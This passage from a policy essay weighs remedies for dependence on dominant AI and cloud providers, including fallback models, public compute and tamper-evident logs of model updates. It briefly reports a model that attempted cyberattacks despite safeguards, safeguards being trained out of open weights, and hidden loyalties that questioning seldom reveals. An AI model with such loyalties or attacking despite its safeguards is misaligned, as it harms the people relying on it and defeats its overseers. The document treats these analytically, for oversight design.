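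The British and European measures make it easier to leave one cloud for another, but they would not make these companies smaller. The largest alternative is usually American too, so a hospital that moves from Azure to Google Cloud can escape a bad contract but would still be exposed to orders from the US government.

### Making it harder to shut a customer out

Abolishing transfer fees removes only a small part of the cost of switching clouds. Suppose the hospital keeps 50 terabytes of records in a cloud that charges 9 cents a gigabyte to move them out, and must pay two programmers a total of $150,000 to adapt and retest its software on the new cloud. The transfer fee is $4,500, about 3% of the cost of switching. Marciniak argues that a right to move data is of little use if other systems cannot read the format. Models can be harder to move than data, because they may depend on one company's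 interface, hardware or licence.

Public buyers can demand more before they sign a contract. Marciniak proposes that they require documented interfaces, logs that the customer can export, independent audits, a plan for interruptions and a credible way to leave. These terms can cover model updates as well as compute, and courts can enforce them. They may raise the price, and a health service that buys for two hundred hospitals has much more power to insist on them than a single hospital does. Gahntz counts public procurement among the few measures that would help in nearly all of his four market scenarios.

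A duty to serve customers on equal terms would stop a provider from refusing a customer such as a hospital, or slowing that customer's requests, to help the provider's own products. The duty could therefore cover latency, which most competition remedies barely address. However, when chips are scarce, some customers have to wait, and a regulator would have to judge whether the provider had chosen fairly. Providers also need to refuse some customers for safety reasons, and a provider could misuse that exception to refuse a rival.

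Such a duty need not cover everyone. Marciniak thinks private power is most dangerous when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. The service used in the hospital's emergency department might meet all four conditions, but the billing office would at least be able to replace its provider without much difficulty.

A minimum notice period would help customers when a provider retires a model, makes an unwelcome update or closes an account. The eleven weeks that OpenAI proposed for Cursor might be enough for the hospital to test another model, but the five days that Windsurf got would not be. The provider would have to keep the old model running on chips it could use for something else. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, since attackers could otherwise use a dangerous model throughout the notice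 period. The US government would probably have relied on that exception in June 2026.

Contracts between companies do not bind governments. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want dependent states to negotiate access guarantees like those used for energy and defence supplies. The supplying government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies first, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it broke a guarantee. Developers would also build systems that let them keep serving allied security agencies, hospitals and other critical services when they have to cut off everyone else.

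Countries that want guaranteed access to compute have to offer something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a framework to build a five-gigawatt AI campus. The Netherlands and Taiwan could instead bargain with their role in the chip supply chain, but most countries have nothing comparable. No court could force the United States to keep its promise of access in a crisis, and American allies built their own navigation satellites because they had similar doubts about relying on GPS.

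### Having a substitute ready

Woodward and Rogoyski think no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training leading models independently. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. The cost of a leading model's final training run has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They recommend that other countries combine several cheaper protections, so that no single failure leaves them helpless:

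| Protection | Approximate cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws its model |
| National control of sensitive data, and powers to audit | Modest, mainly legal work | Foreigners can see the data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects small countries |
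| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Nobody can judge or operate the models |

These are their own order-of-magnitude estimates. The strategy also includes access guarantees, computing centres shared with neighbouring countries, and ordinary cyber security. They think a country with little money would get more protection from securing its existing systems than from training a model, because AI-run attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software.

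For an organisation like the hospital, the strategy means having two independent suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, and an open-weight model as a fallback. The hospital would regularly practise switching to the fallback. If its main supplier then withdrew a model, the hospital would still get summaries, though poorer ones. However, using a Chinese supplier for patient records could create a new risk, and many hospitals would not be allowed to do it.

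The fallback needs its own machines. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At the cost per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, that is $2 million to $3 million, before staff and electricity. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, each weight takes one byte and each request needs 10 gigabytes, the machines could handle:

(64 × 80 − 2,800) ÷ 10 = 232 requests at once

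A health ministry could afford to keep machines near its emergency departments, but most hospitals could not afford to do so alone. Having the machines nearby would protect the ministry from a provider that slowed its service.

The ministry should store the weights itself, because American limits on Chinese open-weight models could close the websites and hosting services that many foreigners use. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the US government gives its own security agencies similar advice. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells them to use several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

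Public compute is growing, but it is still small compared with the largest private sites. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public compute twentyfold by 2030, and its public AI capacity grew about tenfold in roughly a year. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading developer's training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and support four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Five of them together would have slightly fewer processors than the 550,000 at xAI's Colossus 2.

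The European sites will also use imported accelerators, and electricity for industry costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States. In a CNAS index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concludes that countries that build data centres to stop relying on American cloud providers mostly become dependent on another part of the American supply chain.

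Countries or universities that share a computing centre have to decide who can use it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for generations. Community members could usually help change the rules, watched one another's use and punished small violations lightly at first. A computing centre could adopt similar rules, but members might still try to use more than they paid for. The centre must also replace its chips every few years, an expense that fishing communities did not have with their lakes.

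### Why open weights and public compute need each other

Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that open weights or public compute can fail if a government adopts one without the other. If the weights are open but private companies own the accelerators, those companies decide who can run or inspect the model. If the public owns the accelerators but uses them for closed models, whoever manages the computing centre becomes a gatekeeper, and the developer or its government could still withdraw the model.

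The second danger remains even when the weights are open. A government that controls the only public computing centre could deny time to its critics, or reserve the machines for a favoured national company. Lovén concludes that each remedy moves the risk of capture somewhere else. He proposes tying the measures together, for example by giving time on public machines only to projects that publish their weights.

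Lovén also claims that adopting only some of the remedies can be worse than adopting none, because powerful companies will exploit the gaps. His opinion piece gives no case or measurement to support this. The hospital's position suggests otherwise, because with an open-weight model but no accelerators it can choose among several hosts, which is better than depending on one developer. Partial adoption is more likely to do harm if it makes a government complacent, so that the government buys a supercomputer but never tests whether hospitals could use it in an emergency.

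Even together, open weights and public compute depend on companies continuing to publish good models and sell chips. These measures protect a country's current capabilities better than its capabilities three years from now.

### Does spreading capable models make misuse more likely?

The most serious objection to open weights is that they also help criminals and hostile governments. Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Safeguards can also fail when nobody has removed them. In tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

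In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies published a statement in defence of open weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it argues that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The leading developers of closed models did not sign, and OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite view that week. Both sides had money at stake, since chip designers and cloud companies profit when customers run their own models, while closed developers lose business.

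A government can keep a fallback model without supporting the release of every new one. A health ministry that saves a copy of Kimi K3 doesn't help attackers, because they can already download it. But publishing the first open-weight model that can reliably write browser attacks may help thousands of people who had no such tool. A government could also fund public machines to run less dangerous models for hospitals and schools, though this fallback would be weaker at cyber defence, where Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap matters most.

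### Who can change a model?

A hospital will not switch to another model, even a perfect substitute, if it does not know that its current model has changed. Safeguards on updates therefore have to work inside the developer, where the change happens.

The simplest safeguard is to require several people to approve a change. At xAI, one person bypassed a review of Grok's instructions, so a written policy is not enough. The servers would have to reject any change without the required digital signatures. This would slow urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's rewrite of GPT-4o's instructions. It would also do little to restrain an owner who can fire anyone who refuses to sign, unless at least one signatory works for somebody else.

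A tamper-evident record makes it hard to hide a change afterwards. The developer logs each update and computes a hash, or fingerprint, from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

new fingerprint = hash(new entry + previous fingerprint)

If someone alters an old entry in the log of model updates, every later fingerprint changes. A regulator who receives the latest fingerprint each day can detect the alteration without reading the developer's secrets. The log costs little to keep, but it won't show an update that nobody logged. The regulator would also need a way to check that the model answering customers is the one in the log.

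Access to older versions would let the hospital refuse a change while it looks for another supplier. Some developers already let customers pin a version, but only until they retire it. A rule could require developers to keep each version available for, say, a year. Developers would then have to reserve accelerators for models with few users, and some of those models would have security flaws that later updates had fixed.

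Finding hidden loyalties requires a deeper inspection, probably with access to the training data, since Lamerton and Roger found that questioning a model is seldom enough. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks. Even a thorough audit cannot prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

### What developers had promised by late 2026

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could see more than occasional auditors do. Dario Amodei proposed such evaluators on September 12, 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to hosting them whether or not others followed. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. A developer would lose some secrecy and time. The evaluators could also become too friendly with the staff they work beside, especially if the developer pays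 them or can send them away.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

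Companies have withdrawn such promises before. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. A public promise still has some value, because employees, journalists and customers can hold a company to it. But it is least reliable when breaking it would benefit the company most, which is also when outsiders would most need the company to keep it.

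The accord is an even weaker check on the government. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and that person would be unlikely to expose a secret order from the president to change a model. Evaluators who reported to a court, to Congress or to several governments would be more independent, but creating them would require a law or a treaty.

The table shows which levers each remedy reaches.

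| Remedy | Compute | Latency | Model updates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Binding, for new deals |
| Separating clouds from developers | Yes | Yes | No | Proposed |
| EU gatekeeper duties | Partly | Partly | No | Final decision expected within weeks |
| UK cloud measures | Partly | No | No | Voluntary |
| General duty to serve on equal terms | Yes | Yes | Partly | Proposed |
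| Exit and notice terms in contracts | Partly | No | Partly | Binding where a contract includes them |
| Access guarantees for allies | Partly | No | Partly | Proposed |
| Public or pooled compute | Yes | Yes, if nearby | No | Growing, but small |
| Stored open-weight models | No | Yes, with local machines | Yes | Available now |
| Several approvers and tamper-evident records | No | No | Yes | Left to each developer |
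| Long-term access to older versions | No | No | Yes | Left to each developer |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | No | No | Yes | Promised, not enforceable |
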